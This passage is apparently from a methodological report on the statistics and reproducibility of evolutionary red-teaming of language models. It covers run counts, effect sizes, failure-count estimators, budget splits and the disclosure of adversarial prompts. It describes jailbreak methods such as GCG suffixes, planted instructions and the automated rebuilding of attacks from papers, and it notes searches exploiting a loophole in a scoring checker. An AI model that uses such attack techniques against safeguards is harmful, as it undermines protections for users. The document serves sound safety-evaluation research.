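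A few runs also provide little evidence about failures that never appeared. If ten runs all miss a certain kind of failure, the chance $d$ that a single run finds it could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This limit is the solution to $(1-d)^{10} = 0.05$. A tester would need 59 runs that all miss the failure to bring it below 5%.

To plan an experiment, the tester can start from a rough estimate of the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$, and the smallest difference worth detecting, $\delta$. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 0.05 level, each method needs about

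$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, if the results are roughly normal. In the ten-run ToxSearch experiments, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten runs per configuration could therefore reliably detect only a difference of about 0.24, which is more than the gap between the best and worst configurations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take almost 60 runs of each. At 20 hours per run, two methods would occupy a single GPU for more than three months.

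### Measuring the size of a difference

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the number of runs, so the estimated difference and its interval should come first. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues also recommend asking whether a statistically significant difference matters in practice. In their example, a new algorithm shortens an assembly process by far less time than the factory's clock can measure.

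The *Vargha-Delaney statistic* measures how often one method beats the other. It is the chance that a random run of A does better than a random run of B, with ties counting half:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\#(a>b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#(a=b)}{n_A\, n_B}.$$

The numerator counts wins and ties over all $n_A n_B$ pairings of a run $a$ with a run $b$. A value of 0.5 means neither method tends to win. Arcuri and Briand recommend this statistic together with the Mann-Whitney test for randomised testing tools. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) adopted their advice for fuzzing.

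$\hat{A}$ is useful when one run dominates an average. In Bhatt and colleagues' five-seed comparison, the search with the fuller description had the higher average because of a single run. That search did better in 13 of the 25 pairings of runs and tied in three, so $\hat{A}$ is 0.58, close to the 0.5 that would mean neither search tends to do better.

But $\hat{A}$ doesn't measure how much a method wins by. If A always scores 51 and B always scores 50, $\hat{A}$ is 1. It can also favor a different method than the mean does. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) describes one system that always scores 20% and another that scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher mean, 20.8%, but wins only 10% of the time. Which is better depends on how it will be used. Someone who can do ten runs and keep the best result has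 a 65% chance of getting 100% from the second system. A report should therefore give both $\hat{A}$ and the difference in the original units.

A bootstrap gives an interval for either measure. The tester draws $n_A$ runs at random from A's results, allowing repeats, does the same for B, and calculates the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The tester must resample whole runs rather than single prompts, because prompts in the same run descend from one another. The bootstrap does not assume normality, but its intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. For the mean of roughly normal results, the bootstrap interval is about 63% as wide as the standard t-interval with five runs and about 82% as wide with ten.

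### Curves, pairs and test cases

Comparing methods at a single budget can be misleading because their ranking may change as the budget grows. Klees and colleagues ran two fuzzers, AFL and its successor AFLFast, for 24 hours on a program called nm. After six hours, AFLFast had found a median of four crashing inputs and AFL none. After 24 hours, the medians were 14 for AFL and 8 for AFLFast. Both differences were statistically significant. Plotting the median score against the number of queries, with a band for the spread between runs, avoids this problem.

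Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues distinguish two ways to read such a curve. A *fixed-budget* comparison measures how good the results are after a given number of queries. A *fixed-target* comparison measures how many queries a method needs to reach a given quality, which is easier to interpret but must account for runs that never reach it. The usual solution is the *expected running time*, the total number of queries in all runs divided by the number of successful runs. Suppose ten red-team runs, each limited to 2,000 queries, search for a prompt that succeeds in at least eight of ten re-tests. Six runs find one after 1,100 queries on average, and four fail. The expected running time is (6 × 1,100 + 4 × 2,000)/6, or about 2,430 queries. Reporting only the average for the successful runs would make the search look more than twice as fast.

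Starting both methods from the same prompts can also make a comparison more precise. The tester draws a new set of starting prompts for each pair of runs, gives it to both methods, and analyses the differences within pairs. If the results of each method have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correlation within pairs is $\rho$, the variance of a difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of runs the comparison needs. Using the same random seed as well probably adds little precision, since the seed doesn't control the target's answers.

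Pairing is a disadvantage when there are very few runs, because the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the rank test for paired data, has a smallest possible two-sided p-value of $2/2^n$ for $n$ pairs. With five pairs, the p-value can't be lower than 0.0625, so a paired experiment needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

The starting set should vary between pairs, because which method wins may depend on it. On nm, AFL found a median of 448 crashing inputs and AFLFast found 1,239 when both started from an empty file. When both started from a small valid file, the medians were 23 and 24.

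A tester who has a fixed number of runs and wants a result that holds across many harmful requests also has to choose between more requests and more runs per request. Mauro Birattari, who studies optimisation algorithms, showed in 2004 that the estimate of average performance is most precise with one run on each of as many test cases as possible. This follows from the same variance formula that applies to starting sets and runs. Suppose success rates vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between requests and 20 points between runs on the same request. Forty runs then give these standard errors:

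| Requests | Runs per request | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15.3 points |
| 10 | 4 | 10.0 points |
| 40 | 1 | 5.7 points |

The result assumes that testing a new request takes no more resources than repeating an old one, and it applies only to the average. With one run per request, a poor result could reflect either a difficult request or an unlucky run, so it makes sense to repeat a few requests several times. If the claim is about one request or one target, testing others doesn't help.

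### When the ranking depends on the number of runs

Testers often run a search several times and keep the best result, so any ranking of methods has to assume a number of runs. The most detailed evidence on how many to assume comes from *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a study of evolutionary program search by IBM researchers. It compared three strategies for evolving programs with GPT-5 mini. OpenEvolve keeps several separate populations and an archive, EvoX also evolves its own rule for selecting parents, and AdaEvolve adapts its search as it goes. Each strategy ran 40 times on each of five tasks, for 200 iterations per run.

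Three tasks came from computer systems: scheduling requests to language models (PRISM), planning cheap data transfers between clouds (Cloudcast), and ordering database transactions. The other two were geometry problems: packing circles into a square, and placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem). Because the team logged every score, it could calculate the expected result of any number of runs up to 40, stopped after any number of iterations up to 200, without new runs.

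| Task | Ranking with one run | Ranking with the best of forty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve, EvoX | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve |
| Heilbronn | AdaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve |
| Transactions | AdaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve, EvoX |
| PRISM | AdaEvolve, EvoX, OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve, then a tie |
| Circle packing | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve | EvoX, AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve |

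On Cloudcast, EvoX ranks last with one run and first with forty, because its average run is poor but its best runs are better than any other method's. The top-ranked method changes with the number of runs on two of the five tasks.

The calculation is simple. Sort the final scores of the $n$ logged runs from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$. The expected best score among $k$ of them, chosen at random, is

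$$E_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} x_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $x_{(i)}$ is the best of the $k$ runs, which happens when the other $k-1$ all come from the $i-1$ runs below it. Suppose five runs of method A find 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 kinds of failure, and five runs of method B find 2, 3, 4, 8 and 10. For $k=2$, the weights on each method's runs, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

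| Runs to choose from | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

A is better for someone who can afford one run, and B for someone who can afford two or more.

The last row needs caution because when $k$ equals $n$, only one selection is possible, so the "expected" best score is the highest score in the data. One run per strategy likewise decides the forty-run rankings, and another forty runs might give a different order. Oved and colleagues measured how often smaller budgets produce a different ranking from the full budget, but this treats the full-budget ranking as correct. They also plot the results without the luckiest runs. A comparison at ten or twenty runs, averaged over many selections from the forty, would be more reliable.

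### More runs also find more loopholes

The extra runs exposed a fault in the scoring of the transaction task. Each workload has 100 transactions, and the program should find an order that completes them quickly. The official checker verifies that no transaction appears twice but not that all of them appear. Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs found a program that schedules one transaction per workload and skips the other 99. The best of these scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. OpenEvolve's best program also dropped about 45 of the 300 transactions, and only EvoX's best program scheduled all of them.

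Oved and colleagues kept these scores to stay comparable with earlier work, but keeping them also affects the one-run ranking. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 over forty runs. If both runs that used the loophole scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which is below both competing methods. AdaEvolve probably ranks first on this task because of the loophole, regardless of the number of runs.

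A small study would most likely have missed it. The chance that $k$ runs, chosen from $n$, include at least one of the $c$ runs with a given result is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With $c=2$ and $n=40$, this probability is 5% for one run, 15% for three and 44% for ten. In red-teaming, the corresponding loophole is a kind of answer that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. More runs make it more likely that a prompt that elicits such answers gets the top score, so someone should read the answers to the winning prompt before reporting it.

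Oved and colleagues also found that the best way to divide a fixed number of iterations between more runs and longer runs differs between strategies. With 800 iterations available on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The exact splits shouldn't be taken too seriously, because EvoX's expected score on PRISM rises only from 26.254 with 1 run to 26.256 with 40.

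These numbers don't apply to red-teaming. A program's score is the same every time on four of the five tasks, and the team re-evaluated the best programs on the fifth. Scores in a red-team search are noisy, so the best-of-$k$ figure would rise with $k$ even if all runs were equally good. Testers should therefore apply the formula to scores from re-tests. They can still log each run and calculate the results of shorter runs from the log, unless the search's behaviour depends on the total budget, for instance if it explores less as the end approaches.

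A red-teamer also usually keeps the findings of all the runs, not just the best one, so the useful quantity is the number of distinct failures that $k$ runs find together. The formula for the loophole gives the chance of finding each failure, and the sum of these chances is the expected number found. For example, if five runs found four kinds of failure, one in all five runs, one in three runs and two in only one run each, two runs would find 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.7 kinds on average.

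### Plain sampling at equal cost

Comparing evolution with simpler searches on the same budget shows how much evolution adds. Gideoni and colleagues tested two such baselines in program search. Plain sampling has the language model write many programs independently and keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a few working programs picked at random from the previous round, without favouring the better ones.

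On nine mathematical problems, with $20 of model use per method, plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. On ten optimisation problems with 50 programs each, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, plain sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, in only two, while sequential sampling did so in six. These results show that elaborate selection often adds little, but they don't show that feedback is useless.

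In the mathematical comparison, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because the experiments were expensive, so some wins and losses may be luck. In a separate test on circle packing, ShinkaEvolve found the best-known result in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt and in one of three without them. They treat this as evidence that hints matter, which is plausible, but if the hints had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur 40% of the time. The hints made both baselines slightly worse, possibly because they were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's usual mistakes.

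Their experiment with noisy scores is the closest to red-teaming. The searches designed procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small language model, and scored each design on only 90 answers. Every search picked designs whose accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions, while a simple majority vote over several answers lost about 5%. When the researchers evaluated the chosen designs ten times, ShinkaEvolve's designs beat those from plain sampling with a probability of 0.49. Plain sampling did better once the researchers gave the top designs a second, larger evaluation before choosing. Giving only the top 20% this second evaluation costs about half as much as evaluating every design on the larger set.

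A red-team study needs at least two baselines. In the first, the same prompt generator writes independent variations of the starting prompts without access to the target's responses. In the second, the search runs as usual but picks parent prompts at random. If evolution beats the first baseline but not the second, the benefit comes from repeated rewriting rather than selection.

Schloegel and colleagues tested DARWIN, a fuzzer that won an award for using evolution to choose its mutations, against the second kind of baseline. They replaced the evolutionary choice with a random one and found no statistically significant difference. The original paper reported that DARWIN had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs, but Schloegel and colleagues could confirm a clear lead on only 4 of 18.

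A comparison at equal cost has to include all of each method's queries and other expenses. If an evolutionary search sends 2,000 prompts to the target and uses another 500 queries to re-test its archive, the baseline gets 2,500 queries. Both methods also need the same judge, the same starting prompts and comparable tuning effort. Oved and colleagues gave each strategy the same number of candidate programs, but this doesn't quite equalize cost, because a strategy that also evolves its selection rule may call the model more often. Where costs differ in this way, the tester can report results against both the number of target queries and the total money spent.

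Unequal conditions are easy to overlook. In one test in the files for PolyFuzz, another fuzzer in Schloegel and colleagues' review, the new method had 58 starting files and a competitor had 39. The larger set covered 814 points in the program before any fuzzing, while the smaller set covered 218. PolyFuzz's developers said they had used the same starting files for all fuzzers in the published experiments, but they hadn't kept those files.

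### Counting failures instead of inputs

A method can find more successful inputs without finding more distinct failures. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 crashing inputs from a program called cxxfilt that AFL's rule counted as unique. They built 812 later versions of the program, ran every input on each, and grouped the inputs by the change that stopped them from crashing. Nearly all the inputs came from nine bugs. AFLFast had found far more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in the number of bugs found wasn't significant (p = 0.066).

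Grouping failures by the fix that resolves them works well for software because past fixes are on record and a computer can test each one separately. Red-teamers have no equally exact way to group failures, but the software example is still a reason not to rank methods by the number of successful prompts.

Every run found the same three bugs, but no run found more than five of the other six, so it took many runs to find all nine.

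### What further runs would find

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a sample of its animals. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzing. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. The *Chao1* estimate of the total number of species is

$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

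where $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of species seen so far, $n$ the number of samples, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice.

In Böhme's example, AFL tests an image-processing program, and each distinct path through the program counts as a species. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The estimated total is 4,944 + 447²/140, or about 6,370 paths, so AFL had found about 78% of them. Böhme concludes that the tester should continue.

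The rest of the example shows how rough such estimates are. After seven days AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was then 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was about 18% higher than that. The 24-hour figures imply a total of about 5,200, which was too low, since AFL had found more paths than that by the end of the week. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out that nobody can work out the true maximum for a real program by analysing its code, which makes the estimates hard to check.

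One likely reason for the errors is that the formula assumes independent samples from an unchanging source, while a fuzzer chooses new inputs based on earlier ones. In the same example, after ten minutes, AFL was forecast to cover 71.7% of the program's statements by fifteen minutes. It covered 83.3%, because the search had reached a new part of the program. An evolutionary red-team search also changes direction as it runs.

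Red-teamers can largely avoid this problem by treating each run, not each prompt, as one sample. Then $n$ is the number of runs, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ count the failures that appeared in exactly one run and exactly two. (Ecologists call this version Chao2.) Suppose ten runs find 24 kinds of failure, 12 of them in a single run and 4 in two. The estimated total is

$$24 + 0.9\cdot\frac{12^2}{2\cdot 4} \approx 40,$$

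so the runs have found about 60% of what this search can find. A related estimate, Good-Turing, divides $f_1$ by $n$ to predict how much the next run will add, which here is 12/10, or 1.2 new kinds of failure. In software testing, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the same idea when no error has appeared. The chance that the next input does anything new is then an upper limit on the chance that it reveals an error.

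False alarms can distort the estimate, because a judge's mistake often appears in only one run. If 3 of the 12 single-run failures are false, the observed total falls to 21 and the estimate to about 30. The estimate also depends on how failures are defined, since narrower categories produce more failures that appear only once. The formula is unreliable when almost every failure appears only once. In the ten-run ToxSearch experiments, one configuration's strongest results covered 20 topics, and only one of those topics appeared twice. If those results all came from different runs, the estimate would be about 180 topics, even though the search started with 50 prompts.

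Even a good estimate covers only the failures that the search could find with the same prompt generator, starting prompts, target and budget. Very rare failures don't appear in the data, so ecologists usually treat Chao1 as a lower limit. It can help a tester decide whether to do another run, but it can't show that a model has no other weaknesses.

### Dividing one query budget

Suppose a tester can send 10,000 queries to the target and wants to measure how well a search works. In the table, 8,000 queries are for searching and 2,000 are for re-testing 20 prompts from each run. The estimates use the variance formula for runs and re-tests, and assume a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs and a success rate near 50%. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on the chance that another run would find a failure that none of these runs found.

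| Runs | Search queries per run | Re-tests per run | Standard error | Limit for an unseen failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10.1 points | 95% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 400 | 4.6 points | 45% |
| 10 | 800 | 200 | 3.4 points | 26% |
| 20 | 400 | 100 | 2.5 points | 14% |

More runs improve both figures, but the search differs from row to row. If a kind of failure takes about 600 prompts to evolve, twenty runs of 400 will never find it, and their standard error will be low only for a search that stops too early. The tester can use two or three long pilot runs to choose the length. If their curves flatten after 700 prompts, ten runs of 800 are sensible. If the curves are still rising at 1,600, five longer runs may be better despite the larger error.

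The number of re-tests matters less for the overall rate. With ten runs, halving the re-tests to 1,000 raises the standard error only from 3.4 to 3.5 points and frees 100 more search queries per run. Cutting to one re-test per prompt raises the standard error to 4.7 points. A better reason to keep five or ten per prompt is that the tester learns very little about any single prompt from one re-test.

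Comparing two methods takes twice as many queries as testing one. Ten runs each of the evolutionary search and plain sampling would take 20,000 queries, and the difference between the methods would have a standard error of about 4.7 points. The experiment could reliably detect an advantage of 13 points but would often miss one of 5. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the p-value falls below 0.05 produces too many significant results when the methods are equally good.

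Repeating a run is less wasteful than it seems, because each extra run is also another search whose findings go into the same list. The runs can also be done in parallel if the hardware allows. A developer who has already confirmed a serious failure doesn't need nine more runs before fixing it. Extra runs are worthwhile when someone wants to claim that a method is better, or that a model has few failures left to find.

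## What to record, publish and withhold

Another team can check a red-team result only if the original team kept the right records and lets somebody see them. Evolutionary computation has fairly settled rules about which records to publish, and most of them suit red-teaming after some changes. But red-team records include prompts that make a model misbehave, and publishing those can do harm.

### The artifact rules of evolutionary computation

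As a rule of thumb, López-Ibáñez and colleagues suggest that a person who has only the paper and its artifacts should be able to reproduce the results without contacting the authors. A personal web page doesn't meet this standard because it may disappear. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, mention crowd-sourced websites of adversarial prompts that have already gone offline. A development repository also falls short unless the authors mark the exact version they used, because its contents keep changing. An archive that gives each version a permanent identifier is safer.

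The artifacts should include source code, because readers who can only run a program can't check whether it matches the paper's description. Even code that no longer runs can clear up an ambiguity in the text. The code should cover every step from preparing the data to drawing the figures, since an error at any step can change the published number. Raw data from every run let readers repeat the analysis or try a different one.

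López-Ibáñez and colleagues also recommend publishing the solutions along with their scores. In a route-planning problem, the solution is the route and the score is its length. A reader who has the route can recompute the length and may discover an error that the score alone would not reveal, such as the program rounding distances wrongly. They suggest publishing a solution checker that is simple enough for people to trust.

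The remaining items are the procedure for choosing parameter settings, the random seeds, all software versions, and any hardware details that affect the result. Only some of these rules work for red-teaming without changes.

| Rule | What a reader can check with it | Fit to red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, versioned source code | Whether the program does what the paper describes | Carries over |
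| Raw data from every run | Whether the averages and intervals are right | Carries over, with one row per trial |
| Procedure for choosing parameters | Whether one method got more tuning than another | Carries over |
| Random seeds | Whether the same computation gives the same result | Needs change: add every model answer, in order |
| Software versions | Whether a different version explains a different result | Needs change: add dated snapshots of the target, mutating model and judge |
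| Hardware | Whether speed, memory or rounding affected the result | Carries over for local models, fails for hosted ones |
| Actual solutions | Whether the scores are right | Needs change: add answers and verdicts, and restrict the dangerous ones |
| Access without contacting the authors | All of the above, by anyone | Fails for working attacks on models in use |

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), which tests defenses for AI agents, describes a convenient format for such logs. Its software writes a manifest for every run that lists the model, the defense, the code version, the package versions and a fingerprint of the attack files. It also stores a trace of each scenario. Other researchers can recompute the paper's tables from these traces and run several of the analyses without access to a model.

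### What a model snapshot has to include

To identify a target, the record needs to include the model's name, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the numerical precision if the tester controls it, and any safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with additional safeguards on Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A failure rate measured on one could be quite wrong for the other.

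The date of the test matters too, even when the model's name includes a date. Chao and colleagues tested GCG, an attack that optimizes a string of characters to append to a request. They optimized the strings on an open model called Vicuna, then sent the same text to dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attack succeeded on 47% of 100 requests with GPT-3.5 and 4% with GPT-4. After they released the prompts, the success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, which they attribute to safety patches. GPT-4 was already at 4%, so the fall must have been almost entirely on GPT-3.5.

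Chance can't plausibly explain a fall that large, because the standard error of the original 47% is about 5 points. Selection doesn't explain it either, because the team optimized the strings on Vicuna's responses, not GPT-3.5's. If patches caused the fall, part of the target changed while its dated model name stayed the same. The benchmark now records the evaluation date with each leaderboard submission, and whether the tester ran the model locally or through a service. Success rates for the same open models differed by 1 to 3 points between local and service runs.

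A team should also record every role that each model played. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that MLCommons, an industry consortium, built from known attacks. Its rules bar any model that helped write the attacks from being a target. After the tests, the benchmark team discovered that one attack had used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was also a target under a slightly different service name. They kept it, disclosed the overlap and calculated how much it could matter. In the next version, they plan to compare the underlying model files instead of the names.

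### Judge versions and judge errors

The record should include the judge's version, prompt, threshold and temperature, its measured error rates, and a description of the answers used to measure them. The description matters because error rates can change with the answers being judged. When the MLCommons benchmark's judge was tested, it missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. Across eight open models, it flagged only 11.08% of answers to plain requests and 18.65% of answers to attacks. Both figures are too low for the measured error rates to hold on those answers.

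These figures must describe different kinds of answers. A judge that flags 37.9% of harmless answers and an even larger share of harmful ones should flag at least 37.9% of any collection. Its error rate on the benchmark's own answers must therefore have been much lower, probably because the 859 human-labeled answers behind the published error rates contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Maple and colleagues warn that the absolute rates are imprecise, but readers can't use the published error rates to correct them. They would need separate error rates for baseline and attacked answers.

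The two benchmarks also differ on whether to reveal the judge. Chao and colleagues chose an open model, Llama 3 70B, which agreed with human experts on 90.7% of 300 examples. GPT-4 agreed on 90.3%, but its owner could change it. To discourage people from optimizing against the judge, the rules forbid attacks and defenses from using it. Maple and colleagues publish the scoring rubric and error rates but show the judge's component models, prompts and thresholds only to authorized reviewers. Withholding these details protects better against gaming, but an outsider can't tell whether a changed score comes from a changed judge.

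### The conflict over publishing prompts

Chao and colleagues make three arguments for publishing adversarial prompts. The code for most attacks is already public, so malicious users can produce such prompts themselves. Most of the information the prompts elicit is available through search engines. Developers can also train models to resist the published prompts. The team shared its prompts and results with leading AI companies before making them public, and within two months other groups were using its materials.

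The second argument depends heavily on the model and the request. It is reasonable for the limited set of behaviours in a 2024 benchmark, but weaker for a model that can do things a search engine can't, such as adapting an attack to a particular computer network.

Maple and colleagues favor restricting disclosure. Developers can't centrally patch an open-weight model after someone has downloaded it, and nobody can withdraw a prompt once it is public. The team therefore assessed each disclosure by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. They also want to keep the measurement valid, because a developer who trains on the published prompts can raise a model's score without making it much more robust.

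Both sides expect developers to train on published prompts, but one sees this as a benefit and the other as a drawback. Both are probably right, because publication helps developers repair known failures but also makes the published prompts a worse test of the repaired model. A team can release some of its prompts for repairs and keep a random sample of the rest for later tests.

López-Ibáñez and colleagues argue that the common compromise of showing sensitive material only to a paper's reviewers does not improve reproducibility, because other researchers never get the material. This objection is strong against a single confidential review, but weaker against an archive that admits any qualified team on fixed terms and lets it publish what it finds. Such an archive still does not meet the rule that nobody should have to contact the authors, but it lets other researchers repeat the test.

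If a paper withholds its prompts, another team can still check a rate or a comparison of methods with new runs, but it can't check a claim about a particular prompt.

### Five ways to disclose a red-team study

**Full release** gives readers the code, prompts, answers and verdicts. It permits the most checks, as long as the target still exists.

**Redacted release** leaves out working prompts and harmful answers. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which describes an evolutionary attack, provides the search program, judges and configuration files but withholds the successful templates because they could be misused. Another team still has most of what it needs to measure the method. Withholding the templates gives only limited protection, since anyone with the program and enough computing power can generate new ones. *REPRO* (2026) takes a similar approach with another evolutionary method. Most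 of its printed examples have placeholders instead of the harmful goal, but it includes one complete attack and answer to show that the outputs are harmful.

**Controlled access** limits the full records to approved people. MLCommons retains every prompt, answer and score for authorized auditors, and by October 2026 one member organization had reviewed the implementations of the attacks. Less formal arrangements depend on individuals. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, invites researchers to request the prompts from its author, which works only as long as the author responds. The developers of REPRO promise to send affected companies the attacks, model versions, test dates and configuration on request.

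**Hashes with category labels** reveal no prompts. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text, and changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint. If a team publishes the hash of its archive and later shows the archive to an auditor, the auditor can verify that nothing has changed. This is most useful before re-testing, when publishing the hash of the final list prevents the team from quietly dropping prompts that do badly. The team should add a secret random string to each prompt before hashing it, or an outsider could confirm a guessed prompt. Readers can use the category labels to recompute how far two runs overlap, but not to check whether the labels or verdicts are right.

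**A harmless stand-in task** can replace the harmful goal. For example, the target's instructions could forbid it to reveal an invented code word, and the search would try to make it reveal the word. A program can recognize the code word exactly, so there is almost no judge error, and the team can publish everything. López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend drawing the main evidence from such substitutes and using the sensitive results only to show qualitative differences. This works for testing an algorithm but works badly for measuring a model's safety, because the model's training to refuse harmful requests may have little effect on whether it reveals the code word, and the method that performs best on one task may not do so on the other.

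| Disclosure | This prompt causes a failure | This search finds failures at some rate | Method A beats method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can re-test and re-judge | Anyone can check the old runs and make new ones | Anyone can check the old runs and make new ones |
| Redacted release | Nobody outside can check | Anyone with the code can make new runs | Anyone with both programs can make new runs |
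| Controlled access | Approved teams can re-test and re-judge | Approved teams can check the old runs | Approved teams can check the old runs |
| Hashes and labels | An auditor can later confirm the text is unchanged | Readers can recompute totals, but not verdicts | Readers can recompute the comparison, but not verdicts |
| Stand-in task | Only for the harmless failure | Only for the stand-in | Only for the stand-in |

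For most method papers, the best combination of these options is probably public code, trial-by-trial scores, hashes and a stand-in experiment, with the real prompts and answers under controlled access. *Silent Failures* also uses a delay, publishing its software first and withholding the full attack files until the final version of the paper is out. A delay helps if the developer uses the time to fix the target, but it helps much less with open models that people have already downloaded.

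### Rebuilding attacks from papers

Withholding the code provides little protection if someone can easily rebuild an attack from the paper. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rebuilds attacks from papers automatically. One AI agent reads a paper and writes a detailed plan. A second turns the plan into a program, using a shared library for routine tasks such as calling models and logging answers. A third checks the program against the plan line by line and sends the program back if anything is missing. The system then runs the attack under the paper's own conditions, as far as it can match them, and compares the success rate with the one the paper reported.

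Rebuilding the 30 attacks took about 28 minutes each on average. Their success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published rates. This average makes the match look closer than it was, because positive and negative gaps cancel. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points and averaged 5.7 points in absolute size.

Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable official code, so the system worked from the papers alone. Its versions had an average success rate of about 86%, compared with 90% in the papers. This suggests that attacks can be replicated without the original code, and that keeping code private may not keep an attack out of circulation. However, the system copies prompt templates from the papers word for word, so it might do much worse with a paper that leaves them out. It also recreates the method, so for an evolutionary search it would produce new prompts rather than the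 original archive.

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the official code as well. The mean success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with a published mean of 77.0%. The code made the attacks stronger, but for four of the five it moved the result further from the published figure. The exception was GTA, a complicated multi-turn attack whose success rate was more than 40 points lower without the code.

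A higher success rate is therefore poor evidence of a faithful copy. In the case with the largest overshoot, the team attributes part of the gain to the rebuilt program handling retries better than the original. They also manually compared four rebuilt programs with the original code and found only minor differences. For another attack, they compared the original and rebuilt versions on three requests, and both succeeded on the same two and failed on the third.

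When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, a different agent looked for the cause and tried to repair it. On six hard cases, this narrowed the mean shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Fang and colleagues think most of the original shortfall came from details such as default settings, prompt formatting and retry rules. One attack didn't improve, although its main logic already matched the official code.

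Some of the improvement could also be luck. The system kept the repaired version only if it scored at least as well as the first, and it never looked for errors in attacks that scored too high. López-Ibáñez and colleagues warn about this one-sided checking. Without the repairs to those six, the mean gap over all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points. A fairer procedure would investigate large gaps in both directions, then measure the final program on fresh answers.

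Failure to rebuild an attack is also ambiguous. When the team used a different model for planning, GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46%, though the paper and the official code were the same. Maple and colleagues, who implemented known attacks for their benchmark, also couldn't reproduce some published success rates. They point to different definitions of success, newer targets, and attacks that transfer poorly from the model they were developed on. If a paper states its success criterion, judge and exact target, a second team can rule out some of these explanations.

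### What developers and outside evaluators report

Some developers now report how attacks' success rate grows with repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives success rates for planted instructions by type of system, number of attempts and safeguards. In a system that operates a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

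If every independent attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, 17 attempts would be enough to succeed at least once 96% of the time, so some of the test scenarios are probably very hard to break.

A single percentage is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of prompts in the company's cyber jailbreak tests. If the remaining 8.5% comes from one try per prompt, ten tries could succeed on anywhere from 8.5% of prompts, if the same ones always work, to 59%, if every prompt has the same chance on each try. Publishing the success rate for several numbers of tries would narrow that range.

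Selecting prompts from attacks on the older model can also make the newer one look more robust than it is in such a comparison. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes tests on jailbreaks from earlier periods and new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds are better evidence of robustness, while the old prompts are mainly useful for checking that past fixes still work.

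Outside evaluators sometimes report that an attack exists without publishing it. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts found one jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Readers can't check this result without access to the jailbreak itself.

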